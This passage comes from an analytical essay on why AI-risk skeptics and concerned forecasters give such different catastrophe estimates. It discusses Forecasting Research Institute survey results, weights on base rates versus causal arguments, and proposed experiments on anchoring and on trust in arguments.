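Once the first steps happen, the ratio of the concerned forecaster's estimate to the skeptic's falls from 150 to 3.5 if the skeptic had doubted the steps, and rises to about 250 if the skeptic had distrusted the argument. In practice, seeing the steps happen would probably make a distrustful skeptic trust the argument more, which would lower the ratio. The test therefore works best when forecasters also say how much they now trust the argument.

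The Forecasting Research Institute has run parts of this test. In the survey that followed the 2022 tournament, the ratio between the two groups' median extinction estimates fell from about nine to six when respondents assumed AGI by 2070. If the groups differed equally on each of four steps, agreeing on one should have reduced the ratio to about five. The result is closer to what doubt about the steps would produce, since constant distrust would have left the ratio about the same or increased it. Too few AI experts answered for the difference between five and six to be meaningful. The best question from the 2023 study was expected to remove only about 5% of a typical disagreement, but it concerned an evaluator's finding, not a step that everyone had to assume.

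A newer survey fixes the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity was:

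| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So a belief about the speed of AI progress can change an expert's estimate fivefold, which is almost as large as the sixfold gap between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts on the same outcome in 2022. But speed can explain that gap only if the two groups expect different speeds, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that they forecast similar progress on most questions. Testing whether agreed facts close the gap requires comparing the two groups' estimates in the same rapid scenario.

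Forecasters in the 2026 survey also disagreed about what would happen within a single scenario. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some still expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. That is a belief about society, so a description of AI's abilities in 2030 doesn't settle it.

### Does a person's style hold outside AI?

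If a skeptic distrusts long theoretical arguments in general, that distrust should also appear on subjects unrelated to AI. The gaps between forecasters on nuclear and biological risk in the 2022 tournament are not enough to show this, because general pessimism could also explain them.

A better test would give people pairs of conflicting evidence. Each question would come with a base rate and a causal argument that implied a different figure, on subjects from engineering to foreign policy. The forecaster's answer would reveal their weight on the argument, since

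w = (estimate − B) / (C − B).

A forecaster who answers 8% when the base rate is 5% and the argument gives 35% puts a weight of 10% on the argument. Researchers could average each person's weights over many questions and see whether the average predicts that person's estimate for AI. If the questions were about past events that the forecasters don't know about, the researchers could also score the answers and work out which weight would have been the most accurate.

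Some material for a rougher test already exists. Many podcast guests talked about several of AI's effects, so a researcher could check whether those who cite historical precedent on jobs also cite it on extinction. A researcher could also run Karvetski's computer model for detecting comparison classes on individual forecasters' explanations of their AI estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues proposed a study of this kind, but their data cover only the AI debate.

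### Does the starting point matter?

An experiment could randomly assign forecasters to consider either base rates or scenarios of an AI catastrophe first, and then the other, before giving a final estimate. If each group considered only one, their estimates could differ because they had learned different things.

After both exercises, all the forecasters have seen the same material, and the order they saw it in is not evidence about AI. People who act on settled beliefs, whether about AI or about the reliability of arguments, should therefore give the same final estimates in either order. If those who began with scenarios end higher, the cause is a habit of staying near the first figure. Researchers could distinguish beliefs about AI from beliefs about arguments by also asking each forecaster for a base rate and for the figure the causal argument gives on the forecaster's own premises. Robins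 published enough for readers to calculate the weight he gave his inside view, which was 40% in 2026.

The experiment would have to be large, because people's estimates vary so much. If they typically vary by a factor of ten, it would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the estimates from one starting point to the other. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants in total. Asking everyone for an estimate beforehand would reduce the number needed, though it might also make people stick to their first figure.

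The closest experiment so far is the training trial by Mellers and colleagues, but they measured accuracy and did not ask whether either kind of training raised or lowered estimates of rare disasters. Field's randomly assigned readings about AI risk were probably too short to show an effect.

### The case that the camps believe different things

The best argument for a difference in belief is that hardly anyone distrusts causal arguments enough for that distrust alone to explain the skeptics' low estimates. The skeptics in the 2023 study also had causal reasons to doubt steps in the argument for catastrophe. A person who accepts those reasons will get a low estimate from the causal argument itself, without discounting it. More than half of the superforecasters who first reviewed Carlsmith's report multiplied their six probabilities together, so they applied no further discount for the length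 of the argument.

Those who see a difference in method can ask where the premise probabilities come from. There is no record of people keeping or losing control of superhuman AI, so a forecaster who says 5% must be relying on something more general, perhaps a sense of how often dramatic events happen. On this account, that base rate affects the probability assigned to every premise, and what looks like a belief about AI comes from the forecaster's method.

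Changes over time support this more than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked its panel how important AI would turn out to be. In the first round, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", and by spring 2026 the most common choice was "technology of the century". Yet their estimates for 2100 hardly differ from those of the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, which Hadshar reports. These are median estimates of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, with the 2026 figures as Robins gives them:

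| By | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% |

The estimate for 2030 is ten times as high, but the estimate for 2100 is only about an eighth higher. If beliefs about AI determined the long-range estimate, a change from "decade" to "century" might have moved it more. Other explanations are possible. The two panels had different members, and a technology can be the most important of its century without killing anyone. Superforecasters may also have held steady because they base their low estimates on a belief in human resilience, which progress in AI does little to change.

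### Whether trust is just another belief

Some people would say that there is no real distinction between belief and method, because trusting a method means believing that it works. The law of total probability supports this view, since the weight in the formula can be read as the probability that the argument is sound. Kahneman and Tversky likewise treat trust in a forecaster's intuitions as a quantity to estimate, ρ. Robins raised and lowered his trust in superforecasters in response to evidence. He told Shapira that he would trust them less if he found that they had incompatible reasons for expecting AI to go well.

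On this view, the two camps disagree about a factual question, how reliable a kind of argument is, so evidence should eventually bring them together. That needn't take an enormous amount of evidence. Suppose a skeptic gives the causal argument a one in 1,500 chance of being sound, and a concerned forecaster gives it two in three. If the argument implies a 30% chance of catastrophe and the base rate is 0.1%, the skeptic's estimate is about 0.12% and the forecaster's is about 20%. Six independent results, each four times as likely if the argument is sound as if it isn't, would raise the skeptic's probability that it is sound to about 73%.

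Six such results are hard to find because they have to be independent and bear on the steps that people doubt. The 2022 tournament's AI results meet neither condition, since they may all have had the same cause and were about AI's abilities. A record of how often long theoretical arguments about unprecedented dangers turned out to be right would help more. But compiling one would require deciding which past arguments resemble the argument about AI, which raises the reference class problem again. The skeptic might count Y2K and overpopulation, while the concerned forecaster might count the physicists who worked out that an atomic bomb was possible before anyone had built one.

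So trust in an argument is a belief, but two people can disagree about it for decades without meeting evidence that would settle it. It helps to know which belief they disagree about. A skeptic who thinks governments would stop a dangerous AI could learn from how governments respond to real incidents, while one who distrusts the whole argument would learn more from studies of similar arguments in other fields.

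Habits don't fit the view, because a forecaster whose answer depends on which question came first has no single weight to revise. Alexander describes a likely example in his own estimate. He had put the chance of doom at 20% before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. When he later gave a pause a 40% chance, he noted that this might seem to require lowering his estimate to 12%. He kept 20%, partly because a pause might only delay the danger and is more likely in worlds that were already safer. He also admitted to rounding, and to possible "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties", meaning a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low. A critic could answer his first two reasons, but his attachment to the number is a habit, which Alexander could test by recalculating the estimate from its parts without looking at the old total.
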